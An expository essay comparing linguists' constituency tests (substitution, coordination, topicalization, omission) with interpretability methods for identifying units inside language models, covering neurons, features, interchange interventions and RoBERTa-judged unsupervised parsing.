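# Linguistic tests for constituents as a model for finding units inside language models

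## What constituents are and what a unit inside a language model would be

In linguistics, a constituent is a word or group of words that functions as a single unit in the structure of a sentence. In *Drunks would put off the customers*, the phrase *the customers* is a constituent. A speaker can replace it with a pronoun (*Drunks would put them off*), give it alone as an answer (*Who would drunks put off? The customers*), or move it to the front (*The customers, drunks would certainly put off*). The words *off the* are also adjacent, but they fail all three tests. English has no pronoun for *off the*, no ordinary question has *off the* as its answer, and *Off the, drunks would put customers* is ungrammatical.

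Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree whose branches join words into larger and larger groups. A constituent is a node in that tree together with everything below it. Which nodes exist depends partly on the theory. Phrase structure grammar, which builds sentences out of nested phrases, has a node for *would put off the customers*. Dependency grammar, which links words directly to one another, does not. Both have nodes for *the customers* and *put off the customers*, but neither has one for *off the*. Linguists can't observe the tree directly, so they infer it from tests like the ones above, which often disagree. According to *Identifying phrases*, a chapter in an eCampusOntario textbook, a linguist who calls some words a phrase is also claiming that speakers represent them as a unit in their mental grammar.

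A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, also handles sentences, and researchers would like to know what it represents as a unit. They have an advantage over linguists because they can inspect and change what is inside the model. But linguists start with sentences already divided into words, while these researchers start with numbers that have no marked divisions.

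### From words to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that, given *Dogs jump.*, each layer would typically produce three vectors, one for each word and one for the full stop. In the seven models studied in the paper, a vector held between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

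A layer adds to the activation it receives instead of replacing it:

new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. In most of this literature, a neuron is a single number in one of these vectors, very often a vector inside an MLP.

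After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B assigns a probability of 0.75 to *essential* after the text *Diagnostic services play an*. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning trace is text that the model generates in this way while working towards an answer, so each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it.

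### Why the numbers do not come in pieces

In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3], the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], and the activation for *dogs jump* is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. The 2.6 is 2.0 from *dogs* plus 0.6 from *jump*, and the 1.5 is −0.3 from *dogs* plus 1.8 from *jump*, so neither number represents *dogs* alone. This is a distributed representation, in which each item is spread over many numbers and each number helps encode many items. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

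Suppose a researcher wants to remove *dogs*. Subtracting [2.0, −0.3] changes both numbers and leaves [0.6, 1.8], which is exactly *jump*. If the researcher instead sets the first number to zero, because *dogs* is mostly in that number, the result is [0, 1.5], which is not the vector for *jump* or anything else in the example. The two words are separable, but zeroing one number doesn't separate them because each word contributes to both numbers.

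The right way to divide an activation is along a direction, which is a fixed proportion among its numbers, such as 2.0 to −0.3. A subspace is a set of directions. It can match a group of neurons, but it can also involve every number in the activation, in which case inspecting single neurons won't reveal it.

The toy example leaves out word order, since simple addition gives *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* the same vector. McCoy and colleagues avoid this with tensor product representations, which combine each word with its position before adding.

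### Three versions of the question

Call any part that a researcher singles out for testing a candidate. A candidate is a unit if the system treats it as one thing, so that someone can replace, combine or remove it as a whole with predictable results. Most of the weight rests on "predictable". Anyone can overwrite a random third of an activation, and the output will probably change. What matters is whether the researcher could have said beforehand how it would change. (Usage varies: in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a "unit" is a single element of the residual stream, whether or not it passes any such test.)

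For a language model the question has at least three versions:

- Is a direction or subspace within an activation a unit, as *dogs* was in the toy example?
- Is a set of activations, spread across several tokens and layers, a unit?
- Is a stretch of written reasoning a unit?

The question about sets of activations arises because information moves as the model computes. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) demonstrates this with two prompts. One begins *the linguist will see the student*, the other has *actor* in place of *linguist*, and both end with a passive sentence that the model should complete by naming who does the seeing. The experimenters copy the activation at one token and one layer from the *linguist* run into the *actor* run. If that activation carries the subject, the model should now answer *linguist*. The copy works at the subject token in early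 layers and at the final token of the prompt in late layers. So the subject has no single location, and a candidate confined to one token at one layer may be only part of the unit.

When a model reasons in writing, a candidate unit is a piece of text, such as a sentence that works out an intermediate sum. The full stop shows only where the text divides. The computation that leads to the answer may divide somewhere else, or may not depend on that sentence at all.

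### The dispute over what to analyse

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have to choose which candidate units to test before they run their first experiment. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) organise their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, around this choice, partly because there are too many candidates to test them all. Attention heads are few enough to test one by one, and so, with patience, are neurons, but *n* neurons form 2ⁿ groups, and the number of possible directions is infinite. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, against 234 components at the coarser level. Choosing among candidates requires an assumption about what the units are, and McCoy and colleagues think the analysis will fail if that assumption is wrong.

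Neurons were the obvious first candidates for units, but they proved hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The company proposed features instead, which are patterns that combine many neurons. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary is not unique, however, which weakens the case for calling its entries units.

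More recent work has partly restored the case for neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject in sentences such as *The secretaries near the cars have*. They ranked neurons by their estimated influence, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons preserved the model's preference for the right verb form almost perfectly, which makes this description about as compact as the best one in terms of sparse features. They argue that earlier comparisons made the neuron description about a hundred times larger by measuring the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons inside it.

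Shilov and colleagues then looked for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words after *an* that begin with a vowel. Removing the group changes the model's most likely continuation of *Diagnostic services play an* from *essential* to *crucial*. Across prompts ending in *an*, removing it shifted the next-token probabilities by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99, where 0 means no change. When the experimenters instead switched off all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that are nearly always active, the median shift was 0.053. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect. The group therefore looks like a much better candidate for a unit than any of its members. However, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of a single layer in only 10.3% of new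 prompts. The other prompts may involve computations that do not reduce to a few neurons, or the search may have missed some groups.

The Anthropic and Arora results are compatible. Anthropic asked whether a neuron has one readable meaning, while Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons control one behaviour. A neuron can respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests and still be one of the 200 that matter for verb agreement.

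Researchers have also proposed units other than neurons and sparse features. Many studies treat the attention head as a natural unit, but *Beyond Components* (2025) finds directions inside a single head that do separate jobs. Others look for circuits, which are networks of parts that together carry out a task. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides up the model's parameters, the fixed numbers it learned in training, rather than its activations. McCoy and colleagues argue that at least some of the units are combinations of a word with its position.

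The word "feature" does not settle what a unit inside a language model is, because researchers use it in different ways. The LessWrong post *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* distinguishes three common meanings: a property of the text, the pattern of activity by which the network represents that property, and an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the word for any subspace, and leave it to further evidence whether a given subspace is meaningful. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, sensibly conclude that researchers should treat the choice of object as a hypothesis and check it against evidence from neighbouring levels. Linguists do much the same when they guess that a string of words is a constituent and use tests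 to judge how good that guess is.

### Pairing linguistic tests with operations on a model

*Focused Contrastive Training for Test-based Constituency Analysis* (2021) defines a linguistic constituency test as a function *t* that takes a sentence *s* and a stretch of words *x* inside it, and returns a changed sentence *t*(*s*, *x*). A second function, α, scores how acceptable a sentence is. The linguist applies *t* and then uses α to score the result.

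In a constituency test, a linguist manipulates a string of words in a sentence and then judges whether the result is acceptable. The manipulation carries over easily to language models, where a researcher can edit a candidate unit in an activation. But no one has intuitions about whether an activation is acceptable, so the judgment needs a replacement. The closest one is a prediction about the model's output, made before the edit.

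| Linguistic operation | Example | Possible operation on a model | Prediction if the candidate is a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | *the customers* becomes *them* | Interchange intervention: overwrite the candidate with the matching part from another input | The output changes to suit the other input, and only in that respect |
| Coordination | *the customers and the neighbours* | Joint edit: change two candidates at once | The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects |
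| Omission | *the loyal customers* becomes *the customers* | Ablation: set the candidate to zero or to an average value | The model loses what the candidate contributed and nothing more |
| Movement | *The customers, drunks would put off* | Change of role: keep the word but edit its position in the structure | The output fits the new arrangement |

The pairings are a proposal, and some rows fit better than others. Substitution is the closest match. Omission is partly reversed, because a linguist looks for a sentence that still works without the phrase, while a researcher who ablates part of a model usually hopes to break something specific. Movement is a looser match still. Fronting *the customers* leaves it clear who puts off whom, but a change of role alters the meaning, as when McCoy and colleagues edit the activations for *The economists stopped the polite tourists* so that the model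 responds as if the economists were the polite ones. Coordination joins two phrases of the same kind into a larger phrase, whereas a joint edit only checks whether two candidates act independently.

No published study appears to have run all four operations as a named battery on a language model's activations, but several come close. Li and Lu (2023), in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*, took three tests from linguistics: substitution, standing alone and movement. They applied each to a stretch of words and measured how much the model's internal vectors shifted, on the theory that the vectors shift less when the stretch is a true constituent. But they edited the input text and only observed the activations, and they had no test for coordination or omission. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024) gives people and language models a word-deletion task and examines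 only which words they delete, not the models' activations.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, ran four tests derived from Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts, but on image models rather than language models. One test resembles omission. Removing one part of a composite concept should leave an empty slot and the other parts intact, as removing *John* from *John loves Mary* leaves *\_\_ loves Mary*. The models passed this test, as well as the tests of whether concepts track what is in the picture and whether the same concept recurs across examples. It remained unclear whether the concepts found this way caused the models' answers.

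Shilov and colleagues work on language model activations themselves and run three causal tests on every group, but all three are forms of ablation and none comes from linguistics. McCoy and colleagues replace words and change their roles in the same model, which covers two of the four operations. The evidence on joint edits comes from experiments with other models and other candidates, so the results of all four operations can't yet be compared for any one candidate.

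## The linguistic tests and why they disagree

In every constituency test, a linguist changes a sentence and checks whether speakers accept the result with the intended meaning. The tests differ only in the change. *Drunks would put off the customers* is useful for comparing them because *put off* feels like a single verb meaning "deter" but fails most of the tests.

### Six tests on one sentence

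In proform substitution, the linguist replaces the string with a pronoun or another word that takes its meaning from the context. Replacing *drunks* with *they* gives *They would put off the customers*. *Them* can replace *the customers*, but it must come before *off*. For strings that contain a verb, the usual replacement is *do so*, as in *Drunks would do so*. But *do so* can't replace *put off* alone, since *Drunks would do so the customers* is ungrammatical.

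General substitution allows any word or phrase as the replacement. For example, *our guests* can replace *the customers*, and *annoy* can replace *put off*.

In coordination, the linguist uses *and*, *or* or *but* to join the string to a similar one, as in *Drunks would put off the customers and the neighbours*. Topicalization means moving the string to the front of the sentence and leaving everything else in order. The results often sound odd in isolation, so linguists supply a context: *They said drunks would put off the customers, and put off the customers they certainly would.*

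The answer-fragment test has two steps. The linguist first turns the sentence into a question, with a question word in place of the string and as few other changes as possible, and then gives the string alone as the answer. *What would drunks do? Put off the customers.*

Omission means deleting the string and checking whether a sentence remains. It works only on optional material. We can delete *loyal* from *the loyal customers*, which suggests that it is a constituent. We can't delete *the customers*, but only because *put off* needs an object, so the failure doesn't show whether *the customers* is a constituent.

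The table applies the six tests to four strings. It uses *could* instead of *would*, which changes none of the results.

| Test | *the customers* | *put off the customers* | *put off* | *Drunks could* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proform substitution | Passes: *Drunks could put them off* | Passes: *Drunks could do so* | Fails: *Drunks could do so the customers* | Fails: English has no suitable proform |
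| General substitution | Passes: *Drunks could put off our guests* | Passes: *Drunks could sing* | Passes: *Drunks could annoy the customers* | Passes: *Beggars put off the customers* |
| Coordination | Passes: *the customers and the neighbours* | Passes: *put off the customers and drive away the neighbours* | Passes: *put off and offend the customers* | Passes: *Drunks could, and they probably would, put off the customers* |
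| Topicalization | Passes: *The customers, drunks could put off* | Passes: *Put off the customers, drunks certainly could* | Fails: *Put off, drunks could the customers* | No result: already at the front |
| Answer fragment | Passes: *Who could drunks put off? The customers* | Passes: *What could drunks do? Put off the customers* | Fails: *What could drunks do to the customers? Put off* | Fails: no question has this answer |
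| Omission | No result: obligatory | No result: obligatory | No result: obligatory | No result: obligatory |

The first two strings pass every test that applies to them, but *put off* and *Drunks could* each pass two tests and fail others.

### Two kinds of error

Osborne (2018), in *Tests for constituents*, surveyed several dozen textbooks and grammars and listed 15 tests from them. Coordination was the most common, appearing in 33 of the books, while general substitution appeared in 8. Osborne then applied ten of the tests, leaving out general substitution, to parts of the *Drunks* sentence. The ten included two kinds of cleft (*It is the customers that drunks would put off* and *What drunks would do is put off the customers*) and intrusion, in which the linguist tries to insert an adverb at the edge of the string. *Put off* passed coordination and failed the other nine.

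Nine failures to one pass somewhat overstates the case against *put off*. Osborne counts *do so* as a separate test from other proforms, although *put off* fails both for much the same reason. Osborne also calls omission inapplicable to *the customers*, because the sentence needs an object, but counts it as a failure for *put off*, which is just as obligatory. The sentence that fails the intrusion test, *Drunks would put off certainly the customers*, would count equally against *the customers*, which everyone accepts as a constituent. Without these three failures, *put off* still fails six tests and passes one.

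If most of the tests are right about *put off*, coordination is too permissive. Osborne finds that 15 strings in *Bill gave you these today* can be coordinated, including *gave you* (*Bill gave you and loaned me these today*) and *these today* (*Bill gave you these today and those yesterday*), though three of the 15 sound doubtful. A sentence of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 strings of adjacent words, which is 15 for five words, so coordination ruled out none of them. A tree that always splits groups in two has 2*n* − 1 nodes, or nine here, so at most nine of the 15 strings can be constituents in the same tree. Most of the other tests identify only five.

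General substitution is a worse test because it checks only that the new sentence is grammatical, not that it keeps the original structure. *Like* can replace *would put off the*, giving *Drunks like customers*, but no commonly used theory of grammar treats *would put off the* as a phrase. An experimenter would make the same mistake by overwriting part of a model's activation and then checking only that the model still wrote fluent English.

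Linguists often defend the coordination test by arguing that some sentences leave words out. On this analysis, called right node raising, *Drunks could, and they probably would, put off the customers* joins two whole clauses that share their ending, so *Drunks could* need not be a constituent. The analysis is reasonable, but it makes the test harder to use. Müller (2019) points out in *Evaluating theories* that only coordination of two items of the same category is good evidence, and that linguists would need a way to recognise such cases without already knowing what the constituents are.

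Other tests wrongly reject constituents. In *I read the book which Sally recommended*, the relative clause *which Sally recommended* modifies *book*, and everyone agrees that it is a constituent. But Jacobson (2023) says in *Losing sight of the forest through the trees* that it passes only the coordination test and perhaps the deletion test. Similarly, *ate an apple* cannot move to the front of *Lee thinks that Sandy ate an apple*, although most theories treat it as a verb phrase.

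### Proforms that skip words

Some proforms cause a different problem because they stand for words that aren't next to each other. In *Robin slept for twelve hours in the bunkbed, and Leslie did so for ten*, the natural reading is that Leslie also slept in the bunkbed, so *did so* stands for *slept* and *in the bunkbed* but skips *for twelve hours*. Similarly, after *that silly picture of Robin from Mary that is on the table*, a speaker can use *this artful one from Susan* to mean another picture of Robin that is on the table, where *one* skips *from Mary*.

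Even when the words it replaces are adjacent, *one* can stand for groups that don't fit into a single tree. After *the big bag of groceries with the plastic handle*, a speaker can add *not the small one*, where *one* can mean *bag of groceries with the plastic handle*, or *not the one with the ugly logo*, where it can mean *big bag of groceries*. These groups overlap, but neither contains the other, which is impossible for two nodes in a tree.

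One possible reply is that the speaker has silently rearranged the words so that the group is adjacent. Osborne tests this on a sentence in which Bill spends time in the mall so that he can meet girls, and *Fred does so in the movie theater*. The rearrangement would put *in the movie theater* at the end, after the clause about meeting girls, and Osborne judges the result unacceptable. Osborne concludes that *one* and *do so* pick out catenae instead of constituents. A catena is any set of words connected by dependency links, whether or not the words are adjacent.

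If that is right, these tests find a different kind of unit from the one linguists were using them to look for, and a unit doesn't have to be a continuous stretch of words. This helps the comparison with language models, because the numbers in an activation have no meaningful order, so it doesn't matter which ones are next to each other.

### Failure as weak evidence

The simplest explanation for the disagreements is that linguists have misread the failures. A one-way test is one whose success is evidence for a constituent but whose failure is little or no evidence against one. Jacobson checked eight textbooks and found that most encourage students to treat failure as disproof. Even *Language Files*, a widely used introduction that warns that a bad cleft sentence doesn't prove a string is not a constituent, asks students twenty pages later to use a cleft to prove exactly that. Jacobson illustrates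 the mistake with an example from another textbook: rain will soak you, but being soaked doesn't show that it is raining.

When a real constituent fails a test, the reason often has nothing to do with its structure. A relative clause, for example, fails the answer-fragment test because the fragment has to match the category of the question word, and English has no question word that asks for a relative clause. Jacobson invents one, *whiprop*, so that *Whiprop did you pass every student?* would mean "What property is such that you passed every student who had it?" If English had this word, *who handed in all of the homeworks* would be a fine answer.

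Müller gives a similar explanation for why *them* can't replace *customers* in *the customers*. Pronouns refer to things under discussion, and part of a noun phrase doesn't refer to anything. Even the *do so* test is open to doubt. *Lee knew the answer and Sandy did so too* is bad, although *knew the answer* is a verb phrase. Jacobson suggests that this *do* may be the ordinary verb in *do something*, which also sounds wrong when used for *know*. If so, the sentence is bad because of what *do* means.

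This explanation works well for the relative clause, but it has two problems. First, *Drunks could* passes coordination, so if success is always good evidence, *Drunks could* is probably a constituent, which most linguists don't want to say. Müller's own wording is more cautious and treats success as a strong indicator. Second, if failure never counted, no test could give anyone a reason to reject a string. It seems better to count a failure to the extent that other causes have been ruled out, which requires knowing what each test is sensitive to. The same question of how much a failure counts will arise when an edit to a model's activation has no effect.

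### More than one correct bracketing

Jacobson would accept *Drunks could* as a constituent. This follows from categorial grammar, in which an expression's category records what it combines with. An expression of category X/Y combines with a Y on its right to make an X, and one of category X\Y combines with a Y on its left to make an X. *Lee* and *bananas* are noun phrases (NP), and a full sentence is S. *Loves* is (S\NP)/NP because it combines with a noun phrase on its right, and the result combines with another on its left to make a sentence.

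The usual way to build *Lee loves bananas* has two steps:

1. *loves* + *bananas* = S\NP, which is what other theories call a verb phrase.
2. *Lee* + *loves bananas* = S.

But in the versions that Mark Steedman and David Dowty developed in the 1980s, the same sentence can come together in another order. A subject is something that makes a sentence when a verb phrase follows it, so the grammar can also give *Lee* the category S/(S\NP). A further rule combines X/Y with a following Y/Z to make X/Z. This gives:

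1. *Lee* + *loves* = S/NP, something that needs a noun phrase on its right to make a sentence.
2. *Lee loves* + *bananas* = S.

*Loves bananas* picks out the set of those who love bananas, and *Lee loves* picks out the set of things that Lee loves, but both groupings give the same meaning, that Lee loves bananas. *Mary loves and John hates studying compositional semantics* is now an ordinary case of joining two expressions of category S/NP. *Drunks could* works the same way, except that it needs a verb phrase on its right.

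Nearly every theory already allows two bracketings for some sentences, as Jacobson notes, so the proposal is less strange than it sounds. Her example is *Roses are red and violets are blue and irises are white*, where either the first two clauses or the last two could form a group. This is easy to miss because both bracketings mean the same thing, but they would differ in meaning if one *and* became *or*. Müller, who works in a different framework, also accepts that noun phrases can have two structures. *A former professor in Stuttgart* can mean someone who used to be a professor in Stuttgart, or someone who used to be a professor elsewhere and is in Stuttgart now.

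Evidence that *loves bananas* is a constituent therefore shows only that the sentence has at least one analysis with a verb phrase, and *Lee loves* could still be a constituent in another analysis. This removes the apparent conflict between the tests, since each may be detecting a different correct bracketing.

The drawback is that the grammar excludes very little. In some versions, any string of adjacent words can be a constituent. Jacobson accepts this and argues that most apparent counterexamples are bad for other reasons. *Owly hated the and loved the bat* is terrible, but *Owly hated two and loved three bats* is fine, so the problem may lie in repeating *the*. That reply handles one example well, but if every string is a constituent, constituency can't explain why *the customers* and *Drunks could* behave so differently. Jacobson looks for the explanation in their categories, and argues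 that an expression like *Lee loves* belongs to a category for which we wouldn't expect English to have a proform.

Jacobson and Osborne both observe that coordination identifies far more strings as constituents than the other tests do. Osborne takes this as a reason to distrust coordination, while Jacobson considers it the most reliable test because almost every accepted constituent passes it.

### Constituents that exist only for a time

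*Order and Structure* (Phillips 1996) keeps a single tree for each sentence but lets the tree change as it grows. In *John gives candy to children in libraries on weekends*, coordination and topicalization pick out different groups. Coordination allows *John gives candy to children on weekends and homeless people on weekdays*, which suggests that *children* can group with the words after it, without *to*. Topicalization allows *and give candy to children he did in libraries on weekends*, but not *and in libraries on weekends he did give candy to children*. Any sequence of phrases that starts with the verb can move, which suggests that *give candy to children* is a group. As with the bag of groceries, the groups overlap, so they can't belong to one fixed tree.

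Phillips's solution is a rule called Merge Right, under which new words always join the structure at its right edge. This is how it builds *the man saw Mary*:

1. *the* and *man* form *the man*.
2. *saw* arrives and forms a group with it, *the man saw*.
3. *Mary* arrives and joins *saw*, which creates *saw Mary* and breaks up *the man saw*.

The finished tree is the usual one, with *saw Mary* as a verb phrase. But *the man saw* was a constituent between steps 2 and 3. A theory that builds from the bottom up would combine *saw* with *Mary* first and never create *the man saw*. *Linear Order and Constituency* (Phillips 2003) makes the general claim that building a structure creates constituents and may destroy existing ones, and that this explains why different tests find different groups.

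This account uses the position of the words to explain why both tests succeed. In *Drunks could, and they probably would, put off the customers*, the conjunction comes right after *could*, while *Drunks could* is still a group. In the topicalized sentence, the speaker starts with *give candy to children*, which is a complete phrase at that point because *in libraries* hasn't come yet.

Phillips also argues against assigning the sentence several fixed structures. Speakers accept sentences like *and give the books to them he did, on each other's birthdays*. The fronted words seem to form a group that excludes *on each other's birthdays*. But *each other* refers back to *them*, and on the standard view this is possible only if *them* sits higher in the tree than *each other*, in a structure where the later phrase is nested deeper. Both kinds of evidence occur in one sentence, so the conflict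 can't be resolved by saying that speakers choose one bracketing or the other. Jacobson would reject the standard view, because she thinks what *each other* can refer to should follow from how meanings combine, with no separate role for a word's height in the tree.

The proposal conflicts with most formal theories, which, according to Phillips and Lewis (2013) in *Derivational Order in Syntax*, either assemble sentences from bottom to top or don't assemble them in any order. Phillips also argues that the grammar and the system people use to understand sentences are the same thing. Someone could accept the temporary constituents and still doubt this second claim.

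For the study of language models, though, this may be the most suggestive explanation. A model of the kind described earlier also takes in text from left to right, so its activation at *could* can't depend on later words. A group of words might be a unit at one token but no longer be a unit two tokens later. Two experiments that tested the same words at different tokens could then correctly reach different results.

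### Whether phrase structure has too many constituents

Osborne thinks most of the failures are correct. In phrase structure grammar, every word is a constituent, and so is *put off*. In a dependency tree, each word is a node, and a constituent is a word with everything that depends on it. In *Drunks would put off the customers*, *off* and *customers* depend on *put*, so the smallest constituent that includes *put* is *put off the customers*. *Would*, *put*, *customers* and *put off* are not constituents. Most of the tests reject exactly these four. *Would* fails eight of the ten tests, and *put* doesn't even pass coordination, since *Drunks would put and piss off the customers* is bad.

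On this account, the tests barely disagree. Coordination is an outlier, *one* and *do so* pick out catenae, and the rest support a smaller set of constituents than most textbooks assume.

The replies object to treating failed tests as evidence that a string isn't a constituent. Reeve (2019), in *Beyond constituency tests*, shows that strings Osborne counts as constituents also fail tests. In *The cake must have been being eaten*, *have been being eaten* is a constituent in both kinds of grammar, but nobody says *Have been being eaten, the cake must*. Only *being eaten* can move to the front. Reeve also finds a test that supports a string Osborne rejects. If someone asks in disbelief *He did WHAT?*, the answer can be *Threw away Mary's present*. In a dependency tree, that string isn't a constituent, because *he* also depends on *threw*. Reeve does agree with Osborne that transitive verbs and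 auxiliaries such as *would* are not constituents.

Osborne (2019), in *In defense of the simplicity and accuracy of dependency syntax*, accepts both of Reeve's examples but argues that dependency grammar still makes fewer wrong predictions. Of nine attempts to front part of the *cake* sentence, Osborne counts six that dependency grammar predicts correctly and one that phrase structure grammar does. But five of those six are strings that can't move and that dependency grammar doesn't treat as constituents. These five count against phrase structure grammar only if it predicts that every constituent can move. Osborne's count assumes that it does, but Müller and Reeve deny this.

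Osborne's argument still has some force. The fact that *must* can't move to the front of a statement by itself needs an explanation, and a theory in which *must* isn't a constituent provides one without extra assumptions.

That saving has to be weighed against what the smaller tree makes harder to explain, and the replies are stronger on this point. Müller points out that a grammar has to give sentences meanings as well as trees. In *the red car that you saw yesterday*, the thing you saw was the red car. Lucien Tesnière, the linguist most associated with dependency grammar, therefore linked the clause to *red* and *car* together, which brings back a group that a plain dependency tree lacks. Reeve makes a similar case from adverbs. *Tom has already completely ruined dinner* and *Tom has ruined dinner completely already* mean the same thing, although the adverbs are in opposite orders. This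 is easy to explain if *completely* combines with *ruined dinner* first and *already* combines with the result, with each adverb free to appear on either side, whereas a flat tree needs separate rules about word order.

Osborne introduces another kind of group, the colocant, to handle such cases. Dependency grammar then has constituents, catenae and colocants, and is no longer obviously the simpler theory.

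Osborne also concedes that context can change the result of an omission test. Omitting *put off* leaves *Drunks would the customers*, which is ungrammatical alone but grammatical in *Flower-sellers would put off the staff more than drunks would the customers*. Osborne replies that this kind of omission can also remove strings that no theory recognises as constituents, so passing the test this way may not mean much either.

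### What makes a group a constituent

A more basic question is what the tests are supposed to measure. Jacobson holds that speakers know a system of rules, and that a tree is only a record of how those rules build a particular sentence. On this view, a string is a constituent if it belongs to one of the categories that the rules use, and a category is included because it makes the whole system simpler.

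*The large flea*, *Grumpy the Dwarf* and *wine in a plastic bag* can all come before the verb *resembles*, as can a vast number of other strings. The same strings can also come after it. A grammar that described the two positions separately would have to define the same set twice. It is simpler to define one category, the noun phrase, and write a single rule that puts a noun phrase on each side of *resembles*.

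Recursion makes the argument much stronger. A noun phrase can contain a clause that contains *resembles* and another noun phrase, as in *The flea that resembles the statue resembles the wine that resembles Grumpy the Dwarf*. This nesting can continue without limit, so no list could cover all the possibilities, and the rule for noun phrases has to mention noun phrases. The category is then more than a convenience, because Jacobson sees no way to describe the pattern without it.

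This also explains why the tests are one-way, meaning that a string can fail one and still be a constituent. A rule for topicalization has to state what can move, and the simplest way is to name a few categories. A string can fail because it belongs to no category or because the rule leaves out its category. The rule for coordination is much more general, roughly "X and X" for almost any category X, so few constituents fail that test.

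Categories also differ in how useful they are. The one for *loves bananas* appears in many rules, while the one for *Lee loves* is rarely needed outside coordination. In most grammars, no rule of English becomes simpler by mentioning *off the*, which is a better reason to leave it out of the tree than the three tests it fails. Candidate units in a language model should differ in the same way. One successful edit is like one successful test, and a candidate becomes much more convincing if treating it as a unit simplifies the description of many different behaviours.

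## What model outputs and probes show about word groups

Researchers can look for constituents in a language model without changing anything inside it. Some use the model to evaluate the altered sentences in a constituency test, others study which words it generates or predicts, and others train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations.

### Language models as judges

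Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020) wanted to build a parser, a program that draws a sentence's tree, without training it on hand-drawn trees. In *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, they replaced the speaker who judges the changed sentences with RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Unlike the models described earlier, RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of the missing word.

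To train the judge, they took five million news sentences and damaged copies, with words shuffled, swapped, dropped or moved, and taught RoBERTa to tell the two apart. The parser then applied eight changes to every string of words in a sentence. For *the london market* in *by midday, the london market was in full retreat*, they were:

- two clefts, such as *it was the london market that by midday, was in full retreat*
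- substitution of *it*, *ones* or *did so*, as in *by midday, it was in full retreat*
- coordination of the string with itself, as in *the london market and the london market*
- movement to the front or to the end

If *g* is the judge's probability that a sentence is genuine, the rule is:

score of a string = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₈) / 8

score of a tree = sum of the scores of the strings in it

The parser chooses the highest-scoring tree in which every group splits in two. That tree can still include a low-scoring string as a group if the rest of the tree scores well.

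Cao and colleagues compared the parser's groups with those in the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with trees drawn by linguists. The parser's F1 score, which combines the share of its groups that are correct with the share of the correct groups that it finds, was 48.2. Always grouping each word with everything after it scores 39.5, and the best possible score for trees that split every group in two is 84.3. No single test scored above 20.9, so most of the accuracy came from combining the tests and requiring the groups to fit into one tree.

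The table gives the percentage of strings that passed some of the tests.

| Test | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Non-constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleft with *it is* | 35.3 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Substitution of *it* | 55.5 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Substitution of *did so* | 17.8 | 47.9 | 9.8 |
| Movement to the front | 5.5 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Coordination | 93.4 | 94.4 | 45.6 |

These figures bear on the dispute about failed tests. A noun phrase is about five times as likely as a non-constituent to pass the cleft test, so a pass is good evidence that a string is a constituent. A failure is weak evidence against it, because 64.7% of noun phrases fail too. With coordination, at least for this judge, a failure is more informative than a pass. Non-constituents are about eight times as likely as noun phrases to fail (54.4% against 6.6%), while noun phrases are only twice as likely to pass. Osborne was right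 that coordination accepts too many non-constituents, and Jacobson was right that nearly every constituent passes it.

However, the judge is far from perfect. Hardly any noun phrases passed the fronting test, perhaps because the judge had learned to reject damaged sentences, including ones with moved strings. The judge also ignores meaning, as general substitution does, so it can accept *stock it* as a version of *stock prices rose after the announcement*.

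A version of RoBERTa trained on linguists' acceptability judgements matched those judgements much more closely (a correlation of 0.73 against 0.21), but surprisingly, its parse trees scored about 6 points lower. Cao and colleagues suggest that sentences that fail a constituency test look more like randomly damaged sentences than like ones with the subtle errors that linguists write about.

They then trained the judge on the parser's trees for a batch of sentences. The judge learned to accept every test on strings that were constituents in those trees and reject every test on other strings. This raised the average score to 62.8, which was 7.6 points above the previous best in 2020. But the judge was no longer measuring acceptability. It now accepted *did so* in place of 73.0% of prepositional phrases, up from 16.5%, although *did so, the london market was in full retreat* isn't English. The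 tests agreed more because the judge had been trained to make them agree, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for the trees.

The most common remaining mistake was grouping a subject with its verb, as in *they 're* from *they 're squaring off*. Jacobson would count that string as a constituent, although it isn't one in the treebank.

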